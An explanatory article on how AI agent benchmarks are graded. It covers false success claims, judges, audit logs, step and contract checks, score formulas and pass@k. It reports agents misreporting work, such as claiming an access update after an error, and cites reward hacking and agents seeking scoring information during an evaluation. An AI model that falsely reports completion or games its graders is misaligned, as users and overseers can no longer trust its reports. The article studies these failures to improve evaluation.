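Searching for phrases is crude, but a person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of its labels. That sample excluded the unclear cases, so the overall share of false successes could be somewhat higher than 36%.

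These percentages cover only failed runs. Someone who relies on an agent would rather know how often its reports of success are wrong, and Advani's counts allow a minimum estimate. Even if every successful run ended with a claim of completion, about 11% of completion claims would be false in the airline domain, 12% in retail, and less than 1% in telecom.

Telecom is also the only domain in which the simulated customer can act on the system and check the result. An agent's false claim of a repair may be less likely to go unchallenged when the customer can see that the phone still doesn't work. Advani sensibly presents this as a hypothesis, because the domains differ in other ways and telecom had only 15 false successes.

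False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before acting. Advani read that model's reasoning and found that it tended to reason that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second part of Advani's study relies on recorded statuses rather than wording. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success". Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never record a failure. Agents with the other two designs recorded success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those reports were false. The agents used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so that figure should not be applied to current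 agents.

Newer agents still have the problem. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, reports that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. The agents usually made these claims without looking again. A separate judge, shown only the last images the agent had received, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agent therefore usually had enough information to know it had failed. The test was small, with 30 tasks.

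Training may contribute to false success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents often leave work unfinished and report on it misleadingly. It suggests that training may reward work that looks complete, though it does not test this. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. If this explanation is right, final-response grading is more harmful in training than in a benchmark, because it would teach agents to make claims that it can't check.

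### Judges and confident replies

Advani also tested whether model judges can detect false success when they see the whole run. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. No combination of five judge models and five prompts scored above 0.64, and giving the judges the benchmark's own description of the correct actions did not improve the best result.

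The agent's closing message seems to cause some of the judges' errors. Four of the five judges did better when Advani removed it, although two of the gains were small. The judges also rated runs as more successful when the agent used confident phrases, whether or not it had completed the task.

These results look very different from Mohammadi's, where a small model caught every hidden fault. Mohammadi's judge had a short written procedure and runs of about six steps, each with at most one fault. Judging a τ²-bench run means working out from a long conversation what the database should contain at the end. That is much harder, and probably closer to what most agent benchmarks need.

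Advani instead recommends a simple text classifier that learns from labeled runs which words and phrases tend to accompany false success. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. According to Advani, when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier but about 45% of those used to test the judge. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes.

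The AUROC figures do not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's advantage is probably real. But its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa. It detects wording that agents tend to use in false reports and does not check whether a report is true. It could help a company decide which runs a person should review, but it would be a poor way to score a benchmark.

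### Grading the records left behind

A grader can inspect the records directly instead of relying on the agent's account. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

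ThinkingBox is a test environment that Microsoft built to catch such failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives details only when the agent asks for them. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the records. At the end, a program compares the whole database with the one a correct run would leave, so it detects unwanted changes as well as missing ones. In 30 of the tasks, a model judge also checks one or more points in the reply, such as whether the agent said that a quiet room was not guaranteed. A run passes only if it meets every condition.

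Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

The same request can therefore end with correct records in one run and wrong ones in another. With Kimi K3, this happened on about 80% of the tasks.

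Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to find out how many would look complete to a weaker grader. In 84.9% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that asked no further question. In 80.9%, it had also made at least one tool call of a kind that changes records. In 67.2%, the last tool result also showed no error, so a grader that checked only for these signs of completion would have passed most of the failures.

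The 84.9% figure shows that a normal ending is poor evidence of success. It is not a rate of false success, because an agent that refuses a request also ends the conversation normally, and a judge that read the reply would recognize the refusal. The figure therefore does not measure how many failures a careful reader of the replies would miss.

Two published failures show that some final responses conceal more than others. In one, an employee asked for write access to an internal system. The agent tried to grant it and received an error because the employee already had read-only access. It then told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." Nothing in the reply suggested a problem. In the other, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay. She had already had the two extensions that company policy allowed in 12 months, but the agent granted a third. It told her that her account now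 showed three, so a grader who knew the policy could have caught the mistake from the reply alone.

The database comparison also found unwanted changes, such as duplicate tickets or edits to the wrong record, in 43.3% of the failed runs. Agents are unlikely to report changes they haven't identified as errors, so their replies are especially unreliable evidence about this kind of damage.

ThinkingBox has the opposite weakness to final-response grading. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader doesn't check the final message, so an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly and still pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but accept it because adding a model judge to every task would make the scores less consistent. They also leave out tasks with more than one acceptable end state, which probably excludes a good deal of office work that calls for judgment.

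ThinkingBox also misses corrupt successes in which the broken rule leaves no trace in the records. Microsoft mostly avoids grading steps because a test that requires a single route can reject good work, as in the Harlow example. But a test could require the agent to confirm eligibility at some point before paying a refund and still accept many different routes.

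## Recording a run and choosing which steps to check

A grader can confirm that an agent checked a customer's eligibility only if something recorded the check, and the record is weak evidence if the agent could have written it. Claw-Eval, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, addresses this by dividing each run into three phases and collecting evidence where the agent can't access it.

### From setup to grading

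During setup, the harness creates a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment used for a single run, and copies in what the agent needs, such as documents, data or unfinished code. If the task involves services like email or a helpdesk, the harness starts simulated versions outside the sandbox, which the agent can reach only through its tools. Each service logs every request from startup, and each run begins with an empty log.

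The agent then works with 11 built-in tools for jobs such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, plus the tools for that task's services. The harness records every tool call and result where the agent can't see them.

The harness loads the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped. It then runs the task's verification commands inside the sandbox and collects the output files. If the agent built a web page, the harness can also render it and inspect the result.

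This timing matters because an agent that finds the answer key can pass without doing the work. METR (August 2026) found that agents in a July cybersecurity evaluation had sought information on how they were scored. Keeping the answers out of the sandbox removes only the most convenient source. Ye and colleagues publish all their graders, and the agent's built-in tools include web search, so an agent could in principle look them up. Ye and colleagues also keep a private set of extra tasks, which protects better against this.

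### What each record proves

By the end of a run, the grader has up to three records.

| Record | Who writes it | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The harness | What the agent requested, what came back, and in what order | What the service received, if something altered the request on the way |
| Audit log | Each simulated service | Which requests reached the service, and with what details | Work on local files, and anything the agent told the user |
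| End-state snapshot | The harness, after the agent stops | Which files exist, and whether they pass the verification commands | How the files came about |

In the Harlow job, the trajectory would show that the agent requested a calendar entry for Thursday at 10 a.m., and the calendar's log would show the request the calendar received. The two records normally agree, but they can differ if the software between the agent and the calendar drops or changes a request. They can also differ if the harness lets the agent's scripts call services directly, because the trajectory may then contain one command where the log lists twenty requests.

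Many tasks don't produce all three kinds of evidence. Only 191 of Claw-Eval's 300 tasks use simulated services, so the other 109 have no service requests to log. In the 38 consultations with a simulated user, the grader relies on the conversation.

A benchmark should also record whether the run worked, because an outage at the model's provider can look like an agent giving up. On the main leaderboard of Xiao's ClawProBench, 45 of the 68 entries ran cleanly the first time, 14 needed a rerun, and nine had execution failures in their original run. Xiao shows each entry's run status beside its score because a score from a partly broken run doesn't mean the same as one from a clean run.

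### Kinds of check

These records allow several kinds of check, some of which restrict the agent's route much more than others.

The least restrictive kind of check tests only whether the agent made a required *state change*. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent gets an eight-minute video and must find when someone operates a machine next to a white wall, then save the time interval in `timestamp.txt` and a cropped frame as an image. The grader compares the interval with the correct one, 5:03 to 5:05, and examines the image, but does not grade how the agent searched the video.

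A *milestone* check gives credit for completing part of a task. In another Claw-Eval task, the agent reviews eight scheduled computer jobs. Two of them share a schedule and write to the same place, and a temporary job is still there after 30 days. The agent earns separate credit for flagging each of these problems, so graders can see how far a failed run got. Milestone checks work only when the parts of a task are useful on their own, so they don't suit a bank transfer, where completing half the steps has no value.

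Checks for *required evidence* test whether the agent obtained the information that a sound answer depends on. In one consultation, a simulated borrower asks about paying off part of a mortgage early. The agent must find out the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme, and how many installments the borrower has paid. Ye and colleagues set this list when they wrote the task, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of what makes a good question.

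Required-evidence checks should probably be used more. Ye and colleagues had a language model sort 648 cases in which an agent had failed the same task in all three attempts. The most common problem, at 21.9%, was that the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data it had.

A *forbidden action* check prohibits particular steps but lets the agent complete the task any other way. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 such rules for 86 tasks, and a program checks the trajectory and audit logs against them. In one task, the agent has to tell a "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the company has three Zhangs, one each in engineering, marketing and finance. Writing to any of them without asking first breaks the rule. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs. The rule is debatable, because an assistant could reasonably guess that a budget review concerns the Zhang in finance.

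A *precondition* check applies only if the agent takes a certain action. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, the checker fails a run if the agent issues a refund without first confirming that the customer is eligible.

An *order* check requires several steps to happen in a set sequence. At the refund desk, it would cover the whole written procedure, from identifying the customer to the final reply. A precondition is a small part of such a sequence, and often the only part people care about.

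### Several good routes

The main objection to grading steps is that there is more than one good way to do most jobs. A programmer may reproduce a bug before or after reading the code. If a task's author writes down one route, the grader penalizes every agent that takes another, and nobody can list all the good routes in advance. The strongest agents may be penalized most, since they are more likely to find a route the author did not think of. Requiring a sequence of calls can also reward an agent that makes every call but ignores the results.

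Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because an unexpected path may be correct. It recommends looser checks based on outcomes, but still asks the grader to judge whether the steps solved the problem safely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, likewise favors grading results over paths.

Grading only the result doesn't fully avoid the problem either. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on Anthropic's article, describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The customer ended up better off, but the run failed the test as written. A required result can be too narrow in the same way as a required route. (The airline might also have had its own view of the loophole.)

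Mohammadi's refund desk gives some idea of how often a required sequence would reject real runs. None of the original checker's eight rules required the full sequence of steps, so it missed all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that did require the full sequence. It caught all 50 faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. But when a real agent did the task, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed.

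The perfect result on the 100 correct runs means little, because the ninth rule copies the script that produced them.

Not all 27 flagged runs were good work, either. In 25 of them, the agent escalated the case more than once, which at a real company could put two people to work on the same request. In 17, it escalated without checking eligibility. In two, it looked up the customer twice, which is harmless. Some runs did more than one of these things. Mohammadi also tried a looser rule that required the same steps in the same order but allowed extra calls, and it still flagged the 17 runs that skipped the eligibility check.

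Those 17 runs are the hardest to judge. The written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving any money, and an escalation doesn't move money. But the procedure also requires the agent to escalate when a customer is not eligible, which suggests that it should check eligibility first. These runs pass under the precondition on refunds and fail under the required sequence, and either verdict is defensible. Someone who writes down a full sequence may decide many such questions without noticing.

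### Order only where the task declares it

ClawProBench grades order only when order is part of what the task is meant to test, as when the agent must get approval before acting. In one task, `intel_h03`, the agent must find the best schedule that satisfies a set of constraints. It may read the input files in any order, and any optimal schedule it finds by searching gets full marks for correctness. The process marks depend on whether the agent read the inputs and wrote the result, not on how closely it followed a reference run. A correct, safe run with no excess tool calls keeps 65% of the full score even if it earns no process marks.

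This mostly avoids penalizing agents for taking unusual routes, but it can penalize them for being careful. An agent that makes an unnecessary cross-check keeps its marks for correctness but may lose some for redundancy or for exceeding the expected number of steps. When mistakes would have real consequences, a manager might well prefer the agent that made the extra check.

The method also relies on authors to specify where order matters. If an author forgets to state that approval must come before payment, an agent can pay first without losing credit.

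### Comparison with earlier successful runs

Benchmark developers can also learn the acceptable routes from agents' successful runs. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) did this with runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

AgentLens first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (which covers bookkeeping and reasoning). The label depends on both the tool and what the agent has already done. For example, reading a test file counts as exploration before the agent has changed any code, and as verification afterward. To test these labels, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 steps. They reached a consensus on 192, and AgentLens gave the consensus label for 93.8% of those.

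AgentLens then merges five passing runs of the same task into a graph. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. Two steps count as the same if, for example, they read overlapping parts of one file or run similar searches with different tools. AgentLens scores a new run on how well it matches the graph and how sensibly it moves between the four kinds of step. The graph used to score a run never includes that run.

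The graph can show where a run departed from the known routes. For one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the graph forks at the eighth step into two families of solutions. When a run edited a third file, outside both families, AgentLens could identify that step as the point of departure. A simpler method, which compares a run with each earlier success and keeps the best match, was slightly better at telling passing runs from failing ones (an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.766), but it doesn't show where a run left the known routes.

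A run can score badly if it takes a good route that no earlier run took. AgentLens calls a passing run with a low score "Lucky", and it classified 15 of the 122 Lucky runs as valid alternatives. In one of these, GPT-5.2-Codex fixed a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator, by reproducing the bug, changing the code and testing the fix. The run scored 37 out of 100 because its steps matched only 11.3% of the reference. The figure of 15 is uncertain because an automatic procedure put runs in this group when they fit none of the others.

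Poor runs can also enter the reference, because AgentLens accepts any run that passed the tests. At least one lucky run was among the candidates for 30 of the 47 tasks with a graph. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without lucky runs, the share of passing runs classified as lucky rose only from 8.3% to 9.2%, so this problem seems minor.

A run on a task from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, is harder to explain. GPT-5.3-Codex passed in six steps, but according to Sahoo and colleagues it wrote a script to reproduce the bug instead of editing the library's code. A run that leaves the library's code unchanged should fail, so either the tests passed work they should have rejected or AgentLens missed an edit.

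The method's most serious limitation is that it needs agents that already pass. Only 47 of the 60 tasks had the five passing runs that Sahoo and colleagues required. A task that no model has solved has no graph, although partial progress would be most interesting to measure on such tasks. The steps that successful agents share also aren't always good practice. If every model skips a security check that the tests don't cover, the graph won't include that check.

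### Constraints instead of routes

A grader can avoid listing routes by testing only the conditions that any acceptable route must meet. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) puts these conditions in a *contract*, which lists the evidence the agent must check, the evidence it may not use, and the dates and access rights that apply. A program then tests the agent's actions against the contract.

GroundEval drafts a contract by recording an agent doing the job and proposing conditions based on that run. It checks the draft for structural mistakes, such as a requirement to search an empty list of places. A person then reviews and corrects the draft.

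Flynt tested the method with 96 questions about a simulated company that has 72 people, nine systems such as Slack and Jira, and 22,530 recorded events. For one question, the agent had to determine whether anyone had created a wiki page involving an employee named Jamie on March 2. The page existed, but the agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it and replied that Jamie had created no such page. Flynt showed the question and the reply to two other models, which rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. The contract listed this page among eleven items to check, so the program could use the record of tool calls to detect that the agent hadn't opened it.

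Another question was whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion by February 24. Her role did not give her access to meeting transcripts. The agent opened several transcripts anyway and answered that she could have known, and the program recorded seven access violations. Under the contract, she could have known only what her role allowed her to open, though in a real company she might have heard about the discussion from a colleague.

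Flynt mainly argues that an agent can reach a right answer from evidence it should not have used. The three published examples don't demonstrate this, because the agent gave the wrong answer in each. Grading against an answer key would have caught all three failures without any record of the steps. The record does help developers understand what went wrong.

The agent's overall scores were also lower with tools than without them. Its score fell from 0.220 to 0.063 on questions about cause and effect, and from 0.487 to 0.359 on questions about whether something had happened. An agent that can look things up should not do worse than one that is guessing, so these questions may be a poor test of how well an agent uses evidence. That problem is specific to this set of questions and isn't evidence against contracts in general.

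A draft contract will omit any necessary check that the recorded agent never made, and only an attentive reviewer will add it. Flynt therefore recommends drafting from several representative runs. The program also can't detect evidence that reached the agent without a tool call. If a developer had already pasted a document into the agent's instructions, the agent could fail for not opening that document.

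A contract for the Harlow job could be short. It would require the agent to read about the open complaints, in either the helpdesk or the account record, before writing the memo, and forbid it to open payroll files or invite any other customer to the call. The contract would not fix the order in which the agent looks at invoices and tickets, and the grader would still check the memo and the calendar entry separately. Before releasing the task, the author could run several different agents on it and read every run that produced a good memo but broke the contract, to see whether a rule was bad or the agent had guessed well.

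## Turning many checks into a score

Grading the Harlow job against a contract would produce a list of verdicts, for example that the agent read about the complaints and got the overdue invoice right but left the calendar empty. To rank models, a benchmark has to combine these verdicts into a number and set a passing score. Two benchmarks with the same verdicts can rank agents differently because they combine the verdicts differently.

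### Adding marks and multiplying by a gate

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. In Claw-Eval-Live, Li and colleagues typically give 15–20% of a task's marks for retrieving the right data, 40–60% for correct facts and figures, and 10–20% for carrying out the required actions. Any remaining marks are for qualities such as completeness and organization. A run passes if it scores at least 0.80 out of 1. The leaderboard ranks models by the share of tasks they pass and breaks ties by their average score.

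Suppose the weights for the Harlow job are 20% for reading the right records, 50% for the facts in the memo, 15% for the calendar entry and 15% for the quality of the writing. Three agents all read the right records and earn 12 of the 15 marks for writing. The first gets every fact in the memo right, but its attempt to add the calendar entry fails. The second adds the entry but describes the overdue invoice as paid, so it loses 20 of the 50 marks for facts. The third gets the facts and the calendar entry right but also opens payroll files while doing the job.

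Their weighted sums are 0.82, 0.77 and 0.97. The agent that never booked the call passes, and the agent that opened the payroll files scores highest.

Actions are typically worth at most 20% of the marks, and the pass mark is 80%, so an agent can skip a required action, such as making the calendar entry, and still pass if the rest of its work is nearly perfect. This is an odd gap in a benchmark meant to catch agents that write a good report without doing the work. It probably matters less in practice, because Li and colleagues give actions more weight in tasks that are mainly about making an update, and few agents earn full marks on everything else.

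A *gate* deals with the payroll files by multiplying instead of adding. Ye and colleagues score each run of Claw-Eval as

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion is a weighted sum of the scores on the task's separate criteria, or rubric items. Safety is 0 if the agent took any forbidden action, which makes the whole score zero, and 1 otherwise. Robustness measures how well the agent recovered from errors that the testers deliberately caused in its tools. It is the fraction of failed tool types that later worked for the agent, or 1 if the testers caused no errors. The pass mark is 0.75.

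| Harlow run | Weighted sum, pass mark 0.80 | Claw-Eval's rule, pass mark 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar call failed | 0.82, pass | 0.86, pass |
| The memo describes the overdue invoice as paid | 0.77, fail | 0.82, pass |
| The agent opened payroll files | 0.97, pass | 0, fail |

If the author had instead made staying out of the payroll files worth a tenth of the weighted sum, the agent that opened them would have scored 0.87 and passed.

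Ye and colleagues treat minor and severe violations alike because, they argue, an agent that takes one forbidden irreversible action is not "partially deployable". That is a good argument for an action like deleting a customer's records, but a weaker one for a mistake that is easy to correct, such as writing to the wrong Manager Zhang about a budget review. They publish the type of every violation, so anyone who prefers graded penalties can recalculate the scores without rerunning an agent.

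A gate also increases the effect of mistakes in the grader, because a badly written safety rule takes away all the marks instead of the few lost to a badly written item in a weighted sum. Gates therefore work best for a small number of precise rules about serious harm.

In *ShellBench* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on everyday tasks, requiring safety as well as correctness lowered the pass rate from 48.3% to 42.9%. Of 84,600 attempts, 40,871 met all the correctness criteria, but 4,560 of these failed on safety. Another 9,870 attempts failed on both counts, so about two-thirds of the attempts that broke a safety rule would have failed on correctness alone.

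There are milder versions of a gate. Xiao scores each ClawProBench run as

score = safety × (0.65 × correctness + 0.35 × process) × (1 − efficiency penalty)

The safety factor here depends on how serious the violation was. The efficiency penalty grows as the agent makes more tool calls than the task should need. It multiplies the rest of the score, so an inefficient agent loses a share of its points. An expert-level scenario has eight times the difficulty weight of an easy one in the overall score.

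Huang and colleagues use a floor in EverydayBench, where a task passes only if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. An agent therefore can't make up for one very bad component with good marks elsewhere, but a small fault doesn't reduce the score to zero. If the calendar entry had a floor, the Harlow agent that never booked the call would fail. A floor seems better for work that is essential to a job, and a gate for actions that the agent must never take.

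### A pass mark that is lower than it looks

In Claw-Eval's main results, the testers caused no errors in the tools. By the published definition, robustness was therefore 1 in every run, and every agent that broke no safety rule received 0.2 before any of its work counted. Someone might read a pass mark of 0.75 as requiring three-quarters of the work, but it required less:

0.8 × completion + 0.2 ≥ 0.75, so completion ≥ 0.6875

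An agent could miss almost a third of the marks for the task itself and still pass. An agent that did nothing would score 0.2.

The video task described earlier shows the effect on a real run. The agent reported that the machine ran from 5:04 to 5:07, but the correct interval was 5:03 to 5:05. The two intervals share one second out of the four they cover together, so the agent got 0.25 for this part, which has a weight of 40%. It got 0.5 for a cropped image that cut off part of a dog, with a weight of 50%, and full marks for the last 10% because the image file existed. The weighted sum gives a completion of 0.45, and the published score is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56.

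This run failed anyway, but the added 0.2 also makes models look more alike, because a ten-point difference in completion becomes an eight-point difference in score. A robustness term makes sense in a test that includes tool errors. In a test without them, it would be clearer to report completion alone and set the pass mark on that.

### How far rankings move

The weights and pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, so it matters whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking. Ye and colleagues recalculated their results with several alternatives and compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation. It is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so each published correlation corresponds to an approximate number of reversed pairs. The rankings below order models by the share of tasks they passed in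 all three runs.

| Pass mark | Weights (completion, robustness) | Completion needed to pass | Kendall's correlation | Pairs reversed, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.70 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6875 | The original ranking | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.74 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 10 |
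| 0.75 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 3 |

Small changes to the pass mark reverse the ranking of only a few pairs of models, and even a pass mark of 0.90 leaves most of the order intact. Still, 12 reversed pairs among 14 models are enough to matter to someone choosing between two similar models.

Changing the weights tests much the same thing as changing the pass mark, because when robustness is always 1, the weights affect only how much completion a run needs to pass. In the table, dropping robustness from the score and raising the pass mark to 0.80 both require a completion of 0.75, and both reverse about three pairs.

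Ye and colleagues also report that the ranking by average score hardly changes when the weights change, with a correlation of at least 0.93. The formula nearly guarantees this, because if no agent ever broke a safety rule, new weights would rescale all the average scores together without changing their order. The result is weak evidence that 0.8 and 0.2 are good weights. A proper test would need runs in which some tools failed.

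ClawProBench is a better test because correctness and process both vary between agents. Xiao recalculated 39 sets of results with equal weights on the two. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the original, but at least one entry moved 14 places. With weights of 0.80 and 0.20, the correlation was 0.98 and the largest move was 10 places.

The two findings are compatible because Spearman's correlation depends on the sum of the squared changes in rank, and a correlation of 0.96 among 39 entries allows a total of about 358. One move of 14 places contributes 196 to that total, so the other entries typically move about two places. A particular agent's place may therefore be unstable even though the ranking as a whole is stable. An agent's separate marks for correctness and process are worth checking for anyone considering that agent.

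In Claw-Eval-Live, pass rate and average score rank the top eight models in the same order but differ on the models below them. DeepSeek V3.2 is ninth by pass rate and last of the 13 by average score. It passed 54 tasks, eight more than Doubao Seed 2.0, but averaged 69.3 to Doubao's 70.4, so it must have done worse on the tasks it failed. Whether that should lower its rank depends on how much a partly finished task is worth.

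### Why long runs need partial credit

On very long tasks, there may be only unfinished runs to compare. Suppose a task has *n* steps and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that every step succeeds is *pⁿ*. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds only about 37% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
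|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A score that counts only finished tasks can therefore hide a lot of progress. An agent that raises its success rate per step from 90% to 95% has halved its error rate, but it would probably still score zero on a benchmark of fifty 100-step tasks. Small improvements have a large effect at higher success rates. Going from 98% to 99% per step raises the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 13% to 37%.

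*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested agents on 32 long everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The projects came from people with varied backgrounds, and later stages depend on decisions, figures and files from earlier ones. A project can take thousands of steps. Projects have an average of 195 scoring criteria, which cover the final state of the applications and the files the agent produced.

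The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project, so whole-project grading would score every model zero and hide the seven points gained from the fuller harness. Those zeros would also be a poor measure of how far the models are from success, because an agent that could complete 9% of such projects would still have about a 5% chance of completing none of the 32. If the 195 criteria in a typical project were independent, an agent would have to meet each one 99.6% of the time to have an even chance of completing the project.

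But the criteria are not independent. Chua also ran some subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria, and agents did substantially worse on them inside complete projects. If success on a subtask did not depend on the rest of the project, the two success rates would be about the same.

The difference has at least two possible causes. One is that early mistakes spread. An agent that calculates the wrong budget at the start of a project may then book the wrong hotel, however well it handles the booking. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line jobs such as reproducing an experiment, warns of the same problem. The other is that the agent itself performs worse as the run gets longer, perhaps because its input fills up with old messages and it loses track of what matters.

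The chance of completing a project depends on how well the agent does each subtask when everything before it is correct. Multiplying the success rates of isolated subtasks, as the *pⁿ* calculation does, could still give a fair estimate of that chance if spreading mistakes explain the whole difference, but the estimate would be too high if length itself makes agents worse. Researchers could learn which explanation matters more by measuring success on late subtasks only in runs where all the earlier ones had succeeded.

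The formula can also underestimate an agent's success rate. Agents often notice and repair failed steps, and successes tend to cluster in the runs and tasks that suit an agent, as GPT-5.5's chain accuracy on EvoArena's terminal tasks showed. The 37% figure therefore illustrates how errors add up, but it is not a forecast for a real agent with a 1% error rate.

With partial credit, agents that finish only part of a job don't all score zero. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark with reproduced experiments, divides each job into meaningful subtasks and checks each one separately. But when later subtasks depend on earlier ones, one mistake can lower the score several times. An agent that gets one figure wrong at the start might score the same as an agent that makes five unrelated mistakes, although the single mistake would be much easier to fix.

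### The case against partial credit

A mostly finished job may be worth nothing to the person who asked for it. If an agent builds an online shop where everything works except payment, the owner can't open it. The owner may also have to spend a long time finding out what is wrong, which can be worse than having no shop.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) grades software as a user would. The software company Replit uses the benchmark to choose models for its platform. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. Another agent then tests each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans across the whole set. A build passes only if it passes every plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Partial credit would make their products look almost finished, even though at least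 a third of them failed somewhere.

Each product has 32 test plans on average. If each plan independently had a 98% chance of success, all 32 would succeed about 52% of the time. The actual figure of 65% may be higher because failures cluster in certain builds, though the 98% and the 65% may come from different models.

Strict scoring can also show progress once models can finish some of the work. Over three releases of one model family, the share of the public products that worked on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%. At 3%, however, the score would have helped little in telling which models were getting close to a working product.

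A strict rule needs a very reliable grader, because the grader's errors add up too. If each of 32 test plans had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good product, about 28% of perfect products would fail. Catasta validated the grading procedure with this in mind.

Partial credit also overstates performance when some of the marks are easy to get. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over existing software projects and had to make a requested change. When they received a correct description of what the finished software should do, the project still built in 96.4% of cases and its existing features still worked in 91.0%, but the tests of the requested change passed in only 9.0%. Averaging the three kinds of test would give a score of 65%, although only 8.1% of the changes were complete deliveries.

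An agent that left the project untouched would probably have done even better on the first two kinds of test, since a working project doesn't usually break by itself. Benchmark designers can find such easy points by grading a run in which the agent does nothing. They should remove any points that run earns from the scale, or at least report them beside the results.

TheAgentCompany, the 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software firm, offers a compromise:

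score = 0.5 × (checkpoint points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns four of five checkpoint points scores 0.4, and the last point raises its score to 1 because it also brings a completion bonus of one half. Finishing therefore counts for far more than any earlier step, but an agent that completes most of the task still scores higher than one that never starts. The size of the bonus is a judgment about how much an unfinished job is worth, and using one half for every kind of work would be hard to defend.

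It is usually better to publish both the share of completed jobs and the share of completed subtasks. The first is more useful to a manager deciding whether to hand over a job, and the second to a developer deciding what to fix. HandsOffBench's published figures count a subtask only when the agent completes all of it, which avoids the most generous kind of partial credit.

### Passing once and passing every time

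All these rules score a single run, and the same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Benchmarks therefore often run each task several times and report two figures:

Pass@*k* = tasks passed in at least one of *k* runs / all tasks

Pass^*k* = tasks passed in all *k* runs / all tasks

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday work in a simulated organization, shows how much these scores can differ. Its best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 47 every time, 32 in only one or two runs, and 15 never, so its Pass@3 was 84.0% and its Pass^3 was 50.0%.

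If the agent had the same 68.2% chance of success on every task and every run, its Pass@3 would be about 97% and its Pass^3 about 32%. The real figures are closer together because the agent consistently passes some tasks and fails others.

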